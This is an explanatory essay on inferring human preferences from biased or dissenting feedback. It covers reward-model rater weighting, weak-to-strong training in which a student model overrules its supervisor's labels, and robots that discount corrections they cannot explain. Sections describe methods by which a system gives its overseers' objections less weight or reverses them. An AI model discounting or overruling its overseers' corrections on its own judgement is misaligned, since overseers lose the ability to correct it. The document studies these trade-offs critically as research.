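Rohin Shah and colleagues accepted the impossibility result and asked how much a machine would have to assume to overcome it. For *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, they simulated people walking around small grids with good and bad squares. Some of these people were short-sighted, overconfident or too cautious. The researchers trained a neural network to learn how the simulated people planned, and used it to infer what those people wanted.

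Assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks was not enough, because the sign-flipped reading also satisfies that assumption. The researchers therefore tried two further assumptions. In one version, the machine was given the person's preferences for most of the tasks. In the other, it was initially set to treat the person as close to optimal. They scored each method by how much of the available reward a planner could collect using the inferred preferences.

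| What the machine assumed | Average share of available reward |
|---|---|
| The person is perfectly rational | 67% |
| The person is noisily rational | 80% |
| Wants are known in most tasks, planning is learned | 90% |
| The person starts out close to optimal, planning is learned | 86% |
| Planning and wants are both learned, with no starting belief | 3% |

The last row is close to an experimental demonstration of the theorem. When the simulated person was optimal, the method with no starting belief predicted 72 percent of that person's moves on new grids, compared with 64 percent for the method that assumed near-optimality. Yet it inferred almost nothing correct about what the person wanted. A system's success at predicting its overseers is therefore poor evidence that it understands their objections.

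Learning the planner also reduced the reward the machine collected. It collected 98 percent of the reward with an exact model of an optimal person, but about 87 percent with a learned model. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan measured how much such knowledge helps. In *Human irrationality*, they simulated people with a range of biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and had a machine infer what those people wanted from their behaviour. When the machine wrongly assumed noisy rationality, its conclusions were sometimes worse than its initial guess, made before it saw any behaviour. In many cases, it did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength. For short-sighted people, even the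 wrong model of short-sightedness worked better than assuming noisy rationality.

Chan and colleagues also found that biased behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour. In a simulated driving task, a driver had one of four possible sets of priorities. A driver who planned far ahead merged between two cars whatever the priorities were, so the machine learned almost nothing about them. A short-sighted driver tried to overtake by leaving the road if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. Watching the short-sighted driver gave the machine about as much information as the answer to one yes-or-no question, half of what it needed to identify the priorities exactly. Chan and colleagues also proved that in some cases noisily rational behaviour reveals everything about a person's wants while rational behaviour reveals nothing. Someone who always picks the better of two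 options never shows how much better it is, but someone who sometimes makes mistakes will make more of them when the options are close.

A biased objection can also be more informative, as in the earlier example of tired nurses who miss problems but rarely invent them. But Chan and colleagues told the machine which type of bias to expect. They used simulated people because, with real ones, they would have had to work out what their subjects wanted before checking the machine's answer, and they might have been wrong about the subjects' biases. Their results show how valuable the right normative assumption is, but finding it is a separate problem.

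In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) examine whether a machine can detect a bias by intervening. They consider a user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates, while an observer sees the choices but not the results. If one option succeeds 80 percent of the time but the user notices only three in four of those successes, the user will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose option succeeds 60 percent of the time. Biechy and colleagues proved that no amount of watching can tell such users apart, and in their simulations the best classifiers scored 50 percent, the same as guessing.

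The observer is better able to detect confirmation bias, in which users overlook failures of an option they already believe in. It makes the favoured option fail repeatedly and checks whether the user gives up on it, as an unbiased user would, or keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to separate the two types of user with high reliability. But the test can't detect the fixed misperception in the 80 percent example. It would also be hard to justify in practice, since a hospital system that tested its nurses this way would have to stage failures at the bedside. Biechy and colleagues warn that 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, and they want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes.

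The hospital can do better, because an observer who sees the real results can also tell the two kinds of user apart. But this works only because everyone in the model wants the same thing, success. Biechy and colleagues therefore show how to separate a bias from a difference in circumstances, which is easier than separating it from a difference in what people want. People also change, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several earlier methods for modelling human error assume that they don't. For example, a nurse who objects on Friday to a dose she accepted on Monday may have learned something about the patient.

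### The same dispute in economics

Economists have faced this problem too. They measure welfare by whether people get what they prefer, but experiments had shown that people's choices depend on how options are presented. Many behavioural economists responded by treating the inconsistencies as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what each person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, although psychology gives no account of how that inner agent reasons.

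One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had been given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but nothing in the data shows whether the first figure is too high or the second too low. They also imagine an ordinary man called Joe who is given Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. If the ordinary Joe is more likely to take the cream cake when it is at the front of the cafeteria counter, they see no reason why the improved Joe would be different, because even perfect reasoning may not determine how much a cake is worth to him.

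The example closest to an AI system is a method that Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed in 2001 for professionals who decide on someone else's behalf, such as a doctor with an unconscious patient. The doctor estimates how much a dislike of losses and a distorted sense of probability influenced the patient's earlier answers to questions about risky treatments, then removes both influences and acts on what is left. If the patient dreads losing an ability more than she would value gaining it, the method corrects this as a bias, even if she would defend it as what she cares about.

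Infante and colleagues accept that purification is reasonable in some cases. When energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has almost certainly made a mistake, because the prices rank the options independently of anyone's judgement. Similarly, if the nurse stops a dose because she thinks it is over the safe limit, the system can check the limit. But if she stops it because the patient would rather be in some pain than be drowsy when his family visits, there is no independent ranking to check her decision against.

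In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) rejects the charge that purifying preferences requires an inner agent. He thinks ordinary facts about a person can be enough. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, it is fair to conclude that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. Joe can confirm or dispute this himself.

In their reply, *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) ask which Joe is supposed to confirm it. Joe regrets the cake when he stands in front of the mirror and thinks about his waistline. But when he is hungry in the cafeteria, he thinks life should have room for small pleasures and some spontaneity, and he might equally regret having brought only enough money for fruit. They argue that nobody has found a scientifically defensible way to decide which features of a person's psychology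 are goals and which are flaws in reasoning.

Hausman's approach is still sensible when a person's own verdict is stable, but it relies on the normative assumption that her considered judgement has more authority than her choice in the moment. For the night nurse, the equivalent would be to ask what she would say after a good night's sleep. That may correct for her fatigue, but by then she is no longer at the bedside and the patient has already had the dose.

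## Rater disagreement treated as noise in reward models

Developers who train reward models usually can't find out how a rater would have answered when well rested, but they can often compare raters who judge the same kind of material. A rater who keeps disagreeing with the rest looks unreliable, and standard statistical methods give that person's choices less weight. These methods remove a good deal of careless work, but they also discount a rater who notices what the others miss.

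### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model converts d, answer A's lead in score over answer B, into the probability that a rater prefers A, usually written σ(d). To fit the scores, the developer minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) gives the standard loss for one comparison:

−log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer).

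The slope of this loss determines how much each choice changes the scores. Its magnitude is 0.05 when the rater prefers an answer the model already scores three points higher than the other, and 0.95, about twenty times as large, when the rater prefers the answer scored three points lower. In the basic method, an unexpected objection therefore changes the model far more than an expected choice does.

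Training a reward model on a dissenting rating helps if the rater has caught a mistake but does harm if the rater clicked the wrong button. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists fatigue, expertise and disagreement about values among the things ratings reflect in practice, and the loss treats them all alike. *PEBS* (2026) adds that pooling everyone's choices fits the scores to an average rater who matches no real person.

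One way to include reliability is to give each rater a probability, η, of reporting the better answer correctly. The probability that the rater picks A is then

η × σ(d) + (1 − η) × σ(−d).

When η is 1, the formula reduces to the original model. At 0.5, the rater's choice carries no information, and below 0.5 it counts as evidence for the answer the rater rejected. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies the same formula with a separate weight for every comparison. Because that many weights could fit any set of choices, the method has to assume that most comparisons are reliable.

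### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate raters' reliability when nobody knows the right answers. They were concerned with errors in patient records, and researchers have since used their method on many kinds of labels. The full model has a table for each rater, showing how often that person gives each label for each possible true label. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) also describes a simpler "one-coin" version, in which each rater has a single accuracy.

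The procedure, called expectation-maximisation (EM), starts with provisional labels, usually from a majority vote, as *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) explains. It scores each rater against those labels, recomputes the labels as a weighted vote, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. In the one-coin version, a rater with accuracy a gets a weight of log(a / (1 − a)) if both answers are equally likely beforehand to be the better one.

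*Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (2016) reports that, if the model's assumptions hold, EM provably reaches the best achievable error rate after one round from a suitable starting point. One assumption is that raters make their mistakes independently of each other.

### Three raters and a dosage error

In this invented example, three people each compare the same ten pairs of answers to medical questions. Raters A and B agree on all ten pairs, and rater C disagrees with them on four, so A and B are always in the majority. Their accuracy against the majority is 1, which would give them infinite weight, so the method caps their accuracy at 0.95. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm often produces estimates of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible.

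Now suppose C is a pharmacist. In each of the four disputed pairs, the answer A and B prefer contains a dosage error that only C has spotted. C is right about all ten pairs, and A and B are right about six.

| Rater | Estimated accuracy | Weight | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.0 |

On each disputed pair, A and B add 5.89 to the log-odds of their label and C subtracts 0.41, leaving 5.48, or a probability of 99.6 percent. The method therefore outputs four wrong labels with high confidence. Because A and B agree on every pair, C can't change any label. A second round gives C the same accuracy of 0.60, and the procedure stops.

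A simple majority vote would have produced the same four wrong labels, but with less confidence. Treating all three raters as 80 percent accurate would make each label only 80 percent certain. A reward model fitted to the raw two-to-one vote gives the answer with the wrong dose a lead of 0.69 points, compared with 5.48 points for a model fitted to the 99.6 percent labels.

Trusting C more at the start helps only briefly. If the procedure starts with an accuracy of 0.95 for C and 0.6 for A and B, it first favors C's choices on the disputed pairs, with 89 percent confidence. That confidence falls with every round, and by the sixth round the procedure has returned to the majority's labels. This happens because it treats the raters' mistakes as independent, and if A and B each made mistakes 40 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, they would rarely make them on exactly the same pairs. If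 mistakes are independent, the ten sets of choices are about 290 times as probable if A and B are the accurate raters as they are if C is. But A and B miss the same errors because they have the same gap in their training.

Dawid and Skene's full table of errors wouldn't solve this, because it records how a rater's accuracy varies with which answer is better, not with the subject. Estimating accuracy separately for dosage questions wouldn't be enough either, because A and B would outvote C on those too. The developer needs some dosage questions with known answers. Without them, the low estimate of C's reliability rests entirely on the disputed labels, and no step in the procedure checks whether a dose is correct.

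### Careless raters and how to find them

C's record could also belong to someone who isn't reading the answers. A rater who clicks at random would disagree with A and B on five pairs out of ten on average, and on exactly four about one time in five. Developers are right to discount such a rater, because otherwise they would train the model partly on random labels.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models carelessness in two ways. In one, the rater switches between paying full attention and choosing at random. In the other, each rater has a commitment level that multiplies the difference between the two responses' reward scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. A rater with a level of 1 follows the standard model, and one with a level of 0 chooses at random.

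*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Yang Gao and colleagues suggesting that corrupted or inconsistent preference pairs may often make up 20 to 40 percent of modern datasets. Gao and colleagues also found that raising the error rate by ten percentage points can lower a model's win rate against other models by tens of points. "Inconsistent" may include honest differences of opinion, so the share due to carelessness or fraud is presumably smaller.

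Researchers can tell the pharmacist from the random clicker by checking what the disputed pairs have in common, but not from the choices alone. If only four of the ten pairs involve doses, a random clicker who disagrees four times has a 1 in 210 chance of picking exactly those four. Golden questions, which are test items with known answers, would also reveal the difference if some of them are about doses.

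*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes a third approach, which scores raters on whether their answers stay the same over time and when the wording or order of a question changes. The developer could then multiply each rater's share of the loss by that score. C would probably do well on this test, since it doesn't compare raters with the majority. So would a rater who always prefers the longer answer, because the test rewards consistent bias as much as consistent expertise. One proposed version treats a low score on any single kind of consistency as disqualifying, which would be harsh on people who changed their minds for good reason.

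### Reliability weights in language-model training

Cao and colleagues adapted EM to language models. Their method, RE-PO, can be added to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In RE-PO, the model in training takes over the role that the majority played in the example. For each label, the method computes the probability p that the chosen answer really is better according to the model, and combines it with the rater's reliability η:

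w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

The result, w, is the estimated probability that the label is correct. The method trains the model on the label with weight w and on the opposite label with weight 1 − w. It then moves the rater's reliability partway towards the average w of their recent labels.

Suppose a rater starts with a reliability of 0.9. Early in training, the model gives both answers about the same chance of being better, so p is near 0.5 and w is also about 0.9. Later, the same rater prefers an answer to which the model gives only a 5 percent chance of being better. Now w is 0.32, and the training target favours the answer that the rater rejected. The pull of this objection on the model falls from 0.95 to 0.27. With the update rate from Cao and colleagues' main experiments, the rater's reliability drops to 0.84 if this was their only label in that batch. Each objection reduces the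 weight of the next, as with the night nurse in the two-number system, so further objections of the same kind would have a w of 0.22 and then 0.16 if p stayed the same.

Cao and colleagues tested the method with two base models and four training procedures. It improved all eight combinations on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. Win rates, adjusted for answer length, rose by 1.3 to 7 percentage points. A simpler technique that treats every label as slightly uncertain did better in two of the eight combinations. The datasets didn't record who made each choice, so the researchers treated all the labels as coming from one rater.

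They also used MultiPref, a dataset with choices from 227 identified people, and the adjusted win rate rose from 36.7 to 41.1 percent for a Llama 3 model and from 28.8 to 31.8 percent for a Mistral model. RE-PO rated most of these people as highly reliable and gave a sizeable minority less weight. The higher win rates are evidence that the weighting helped overall, but they don't show that any particular person in that minority was wrong. An AI judge might also miss the same things the majority missed.

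Cao and colleagues proved that the method recovers each rater's true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could cause the method to assign high confidence to wrong labels, though they didn't see this happen. In a test with artificial errors, the estimates closely followed the correct values, but "correct" meant agreeing with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

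A developer can make such a standard explicit by having an AI judge discard the human labels it confidently contradicts. The judge would keep the pharmacist's four choices if it checked the doses, but discard them if it missed the same errors as A and B. This filter needs its own test on questions whose answers relevant experts have established.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond discounting a rater's choices. Its method, designed for training simulated robots, gives each rater a trust value that can be negative and multiplies the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by that value. If a rater consistently opposes the learned scores, the method reverses that rater's choices and uses them as evidence. This makes sense for saboteurs, whose choices are informative once reversed.

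Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on simulated raters, with 200 runs for each mixture. With three reliable raters and one hostile one, it learned the right scores in every run. With one reliable rater and three hostile ones, it never learned them and reversed the reliable rater's choices. The researchers also tried all 66 mixtures of ten raters, each of whom was reliable, random or hostile. The method succeeded about 99 percent of the time when reliable raters outnumbered hostile ones, and failed once the hostile ones were in the majority. The researchers call this "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee".

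The outcome also depended on the initial scores. With three reliable raters and one saboteur, the success rate fell from 100 to 36 percent when the scores started from large random values instead of zero. The random scores favoured some answers before anyone had rated them, and raters who happened to agree with those scores gained trust.

In the dosage example, C, the pharmacist, usually agrees with the others, so this method would only give C's ratings less weight. But if C rated only dosage questions, C would disagree with the learned scores every time, and the method could then count each of C's warnings as a vote for the wrong dose.

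### When there is no single right answer

All of these reliability estimates assume that one answer is truly better, but careful readers still disagree on many questions. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports agreement on two well-known datasets using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 100 percent means complete agreement. Kappa was 27 percent for emotions in text and 46 percent for hate speech. A method that assumes a single true answer would have to attribute all the remaining disagreement to unreliable raters.

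Researchers objected to treating disagreement as noise well before the current reward models. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) pointed out that majority voting can remove minority perspectives from the data and make labels less consistent. Two sentences with similar content may get opposite labels even if every rater applied a steady standard. The paper also challenged the assumption that a rater's judgements on different items are unrelated, since they often follow from the same outlook.

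*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that keeps raters' outlooks separate by learning to predict how each rater would label a new item. The developer specifies a jury by assigning seats to people with particular characteristics. The system repeatedly draws jurors who fit, predicts their decisions and combines the results. For example, a developer could reserve seats for pharmacists whenever a question involves a dose. Specifying the jury makes the choice of whose judgement counts visible, though someone still has to know that pharmacists are relevant.

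*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) addresses what it calls hidden context, meaning anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as C's knowledge of doses. The method learns a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. Suppose A and B each give an answer 2 points and C gives it −3. The average is slightly positive, but a risk-averse system could reject the answer based on the low end of the range. This gives a rare, well-founded warning more influence even when no one knows who is right, but it does the same for unfounded ones.

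*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares reward models trained on the actual split of votes with models trained only on the majority's choice, and with models that predict both an average score and a spread. It uses four datasets of about 8,000 to 40,000 examples each, in which several people judged each comparison. PEBS adjusts scores for how each rater uses the scale, and pulls those adjustments towards what is typical of the group. This can correct for a strict or lenient rater without treating strictness as error.

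Separating error from disagreement takes more data than developers often collect. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined the same hate-speech dataset, in which three people labelled each post. It found that training on the majority's labels made models overconfident at the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts, where people disagree. But three raters per post were too few to show whether a two-to-one split reflected different standards or one person's misreading. The experiments used a single small language model, and the paper only hypothesizes that the finding extends to reward models. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), whose last word is German for "end in itself", argues for publishing each rater's choices separately. It cites an analysis finding that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting raters' backgrounds or training after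 2022.

Keeping minority views in the data doesn't ensure that they affect the result. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that a method can take account of diverse opinions and still select one target answer. Treating every objection as a minority view is also risky, because some objections are factual corrections. The pharmacist's objection is one of these, since the dose is wrong. A reward model that accurately represented it as the view of one rater in three would still treat it as information about the rater, not about the dose.

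### Training a model to overrule its supervisor

Reliability weighting often lets a model's own predictions influence its training labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI did this deliberately in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), which studied how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Since such systems weren't available, the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one as the student.

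They first trained the small model on correct answers, then used its predictions, errors included, as labels for the large model. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (best possible − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 70 and the copy trained on correct answers 80, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that only imitated its supervisor would recover none of it.

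Ordinary training already did better than imitation. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. But they also learned some of the supervisor's errors, so the researchers added an "auxiliary confidence loss". In the formula below, CE stands for cross-entropy, a penalty for predictions that differ from a target:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, supervisor's label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer).

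The student's own answer is its current prediction, rounded to yes or no. The researchers set the rounding cut-off so that half the answers in each batch were yes, which matched the balance of their data. They raised α gradually over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the supervisor is 90 percent sure that an answer is "no", while the student leans towards "yes". If α is 0.75, the combined target is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1, which is about 78 percent "yes". Even if the supervisor were completely certain, the target would still be 75 percent "yes". The supervisor's label on this example therefore can't make the target favor "no", although labels on other examples can still change what the student believes.

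With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. The student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, as the researchers had hoped. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than ordinary training. A student's confidence is a poor reason to overrule its supervisor when the student is only slightly more capable. On some tasks, the loss made little difference or hurt performance.

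The results were weakest on the task closest to this section's subject, predicting the human preferences used to train ChatGPT's reward models. With ordinary training, students recovered only about 10 percent of the gap. Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the ratings, helped most, improving recovery by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

Burns and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could check when the student was right to disagree. They warn that people may make different kinds of errors than small models do. Their students had also learned from human writing, so they may already have seen much of what the tasks required. A future system that exceeded human ability would have no such examples to learn from, and its supervisors would have no correct answers to check it against.

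Later studies found the confidence loss less effective in other settings. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) tested it on GPT-2-series models, using data about harmless answers, and found only a slight improvement. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) found that weak-to-strong training can fail on data with misleading cues, such as photographs in which water birds usually appear against water. Its proposed remedy retrains the student on the examples it is most confident about, which still relies on the student's own judgement.

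Other researchers have tried to make overruling more selective. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses a classifier to decide when the student should replace the supervisor's label with its own. *Trust Functions* (2026) treats the problem as learning which labels to trust, and notes that confidently wrong labels are especially harmful when new cases differ from the training data. Average accuracy may not reveal whether a student is overruling the right labels. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) found that failures in the supervisor's blind spots were most consistently associated with high variance in the strong model.

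In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem to a team of nine AI agents. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered 23 percent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 percent within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The supervisor and student were both small models, with roughly half a billion and four billion parameters.

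One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78 percent of the gap, closely resembles Dawid and Skene's. It estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of examples, partly from whether the supervisor's label agrees with the student's initial prediction. Where the supervisor appears unreliable, the method falls back on that prediction. When the researchers tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4.0 with Anthropic's own training system, the result improved by half a percentage point, which could have been chance. The model's initial preferences between the answers were too weak to correct the labels, though the researchers suspect a better way of asking for them would have helped.

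## Corrections the machine has no concept for

A reward model that discounts the pharmacist's choices could still learn about dosage errors if its developer gave those choices more weight. Many robots, however, score their movements on a short, fixed list of features. If the list leaves out what a person cares about, giving that person's corrections more weight won't help.

### How a push becomes a preference

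Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee from a shelf to a table. Its designers have listed features that people may care about, such as the mug's height above the table and how close it comes to a laptop. For each possible path, the robot totals each feature along the path, multiplies each total by a weight, and adds the results. It then takes the path with the lowest sum. The weights represent the person's preferences, which the robot has to learn.

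If the mug is too high, the person can push the arm down. The robot bends the rest of its planned path in the direction of the push, then compares the feature totals on the bent path with those on the original. Under the standard rule, which Andrea Bajcsy and colleagues used in 2017, each weight changes like this:

new weight = old weight − α × (total on bent path − total on original path).

The constant α sets how fast the robot learns. A downward push reduces the height total, so the robot raises its weight on height and carries the mug lower from then on.

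The rule assumes that every push concerns something on the list. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a push that doesn't. A woman pushes the robot's arm away from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. Her push also happens to bring the arm nearer the table, so the robot learns to stay near the table. She then has to undo a mistake that her own correction caused. To prevent this, the researchers made the robot learn less from pushes that its features explain badly.

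### Situational confidence

Their method assumes that people don't waste effort. It takes the changes that a push made to the listed features and calculates the weakest push that would have made the same changes. If the real push was much stronger, the person was probably trying to do something else. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, call the resulting measure situational confidence:

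situational confidence = k / (2λ × (actual effort² − least effort²)).

Here k is the number of dimensions in which a push can vary, and λ reflects how much people dislike effort. Suppose, for simplicity, that only the downward part of a push changes the mug's height. A push with 3 units of downward force and 1 unit of sideways force has a squared effort of 10. The minimum needed to lower the mug that far is 9, so the difference is 1. If the sideways force is 4 units instead, the squared effort is 25 and the difference is 16. Situational confidence is sixteen times lower for the second push, although both lower the mug equally.

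To turn this measure into a probability, the researchers recorded pushes whose purpose they knew. They then compared the values they got when the relevant feature was on the robot's list with those they got when it was missing. The new rule adds one factor, g:

new weight = old weight − α × g × (total on bent path − total on original path).

The factor g is the probability that the listed features explain the push, given its situational confidence and the changes it made. The robot follows the standard rule when g is 1 and learns nothing when g is 0. The model treats the effects of an unexplained push as random variation around the planned path.

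The measure comes from the formula for noisy rationality, where the same parameter describes how reliably a person picks better options. In 2018, Bobu and colleagues called it a "rationality coefficient" and said their method detected irrationality. In 2020, they reinterpreted the parameter as the robot's confidence in its own model. The calculation is nearly identical, but they now take a low value as a sign of a gap in the robot's list rather than a fault in the person.

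A robot with low situational confidence still has to decide what to do. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with someone could stop and ask for clarification. They say it may be appropriate for a robot that works close to a person and receives occasional corrections to dismiss the ones it can't explain and carry on.

### Keeping a mug upright

In the clearest example, the robot's only feature is distance from the table. The person may push the arm down towards the table or turn the gripper to keep the mug upright. Turning the gripper also shifts the arm a little, which changes its distance from the table. Suppose, with invented numbers, that either correction reduces the distance total by 0.4 and α is 1.

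| Correction | g | Change in weight, standard rule | Change in weight, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing down towards the table | 0.9 | +0.40 | +0.36 |
| Turning the mug upright | 0.1 | +0.40 | +0.04 |

Under the standard rule, the robot treats both corrections as requests to move closer to the table. When Bobu and colleagues tested this case, attempts to straighten the mug produced false weights and an oscillating path. With the new rule, the path stayed smooth and the weight changed much less. When the person did want the mug nearer the table, the robot learned the right weight under either rule.

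But the person who wanted the mug upright still doesn't get what she asked for. Nothing in the robot's objective favours an upright mug, so the robot has no reason to keep it level after she lets go. Bobu and colleagues say their method doesn't let the robot "magically learn the correct behavior".

### What the experiments found

The researchers first asked 12 people to correct a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup. Each person tried to change the cup's angle, its distance from the table or its distance from their body, with a single push per run. The robot learned nothing during these runs. Afterwards, the researchers calculated what the robot's situational confidence would have been with different features on its list. It was significantly higher when the list included the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017), and close to zero when it didn't. Pushes meant to correct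 an unlisted feature still changed the listed ones noticeably, which supports the researchers' concern about false lessons.

Another 12 people corrected a robot that was learning as it moved. In two tasks it carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each kind of mistake, the robot's list of features included the relevant one in one task but not in the other. Everyone tried both learning rules without being told how they worked. The researchers showed participants the path to teach, so that everyone had the same goal.

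The study measured the gap between the feature values of the robot's path and the desired path. When the feature was missing from the robot's list, the gap was significantly smaller with the new rule (p = 0.001). When the feature was on the list, the two rules did about equally well. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new rule (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task as they wanted or at understanding what they wanted. With only 12 participants, ten of them from technical backgrounds, the study could have missed a modest difference. But these ratings would also make sense if the new rule prevents wrong lessons without teaching the right one.

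### Meaningful and clumsy corrections look alike

Situational confidence is low both when a person who wants the mug lower pushes it mostly sideways and when a person skilfully straightens the mug but the robot has no feature for its angle. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell whether the error is in the robot's list of features or in its model of human behaviour.

Both kinds of confusion appeared when 12 people guided the arm through a whole task. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot's formula favoured lowering it to table height immediately and keeping it there, so natural movements looked like poor ones. Combining all 12 demonstrations let the robot identify the right preference.

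More demonstrations didn't help when the feature was missing. People guided the cup away from their bodies, which the robot couldn't represent. Situational confidence was low, and it was even lower after all 12 demonstrations. Twelve people making the same unusual movement is good evidence that the movement is deliberate, because clumsy movements would vary. The calculation doesn't use this evidence because it only measures how well each movement fits the features already on the list.

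The robot also made the reverse error when it started from a different position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot concluded, with high situational confidence, that people wanted the cup kept away from the laptop. A longer list of features would make this error more likely, because a robot with many possible explanations can usually find one that fits. Bobu and colleagues call this perhaps the biggest limitation of their work, and say that only large amounts of varied human input can reduce it.

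The hospital system could fail in the same way. If it represents a patient only by weight, blood results and drug levels, it cannot represent his wish to be awake when his family visits. A nurse who stops a dose for that reason will seem to be acting at random. Her position resembles what philosophers call hermeneutical injustice, except that she has the missing concept and could explain it if the system prompted her for a reason.

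### When people choose to push

Learning from corrections also depends on when people step in. Many methods assume that people push only when the robot is about to make a mistake, and some treat the absence of a push as approval. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such assumptions with 60 people, who each supervised a robot through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 75 percent of attempts for half the participants and 25 percent for the others.

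The paper reports that people failed to correct 11.3 percent of the weaker robot's impending failures but only 2.8 percent of the stronger robot's. These figures don't fit the study's design. The weaker robot was due to fail 48 times, so missing 11.3 percent would leave about five uncorrected failures and at most 16 successes. Failures would then be about a quarter of its uncorrected attempts, but the paper gives that share as 4.1 percent. The numbers fit for both robots if the two measures were swapped. In that case, people missed 7.1 percent of the stronger robot's failures and 4.1 percent of the weaker one's, which reverses the published conclusion. On either reading, people let some failures pass, so a robot shouldn't treat silence as reliable approval.

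With two of the three styles of movement tested, people also stepped in earlier when the robot was more competent. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected more of a competent robot, so the same push may mean different things depending on the robot's record. People who used more effort tended to correct the robot more precisely, but the correlation was weak, so it gives only limited support to methods such as situational confidence, which use effort to judge what a person meant.

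The timing of a correction can be informative even if the movement is clumsy. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876 corrections from a study with 120 participants. Its method assumes that a corrected path is better than the one it replaced, but not that it is ideal. It also assumes that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting worse just before they stepped in. What people did after stepping in was especially useful for inferring their goal, while what happened beforehand was better for predicting when they would step in. A combined model did well at both, including for people whose corrections it hadn't been trained on. But it described the robot's behaviour with a fixed set of features, and the study didn't test whether a robot using it would behave better.

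### Teaching the missing feature

A robot that detects an unexplained push can ask the person to teach it what is missing. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot does this when its situational confidence falls below a threshold. If the person was trying to protect a laptop, she places the arm above it and moves the arm away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this from several heights and in several directions.

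The researchers call these movements feature traces. A neural network learns a score that starts near 1 on each trace and falls towards 0. Every pair of positions on a trace is a training example, so a trace with 20 positions provides 190. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then returns to the push it couldn't explain and learns from it. An objection that the earlier method would have discounted now changes the robot's behaviour.

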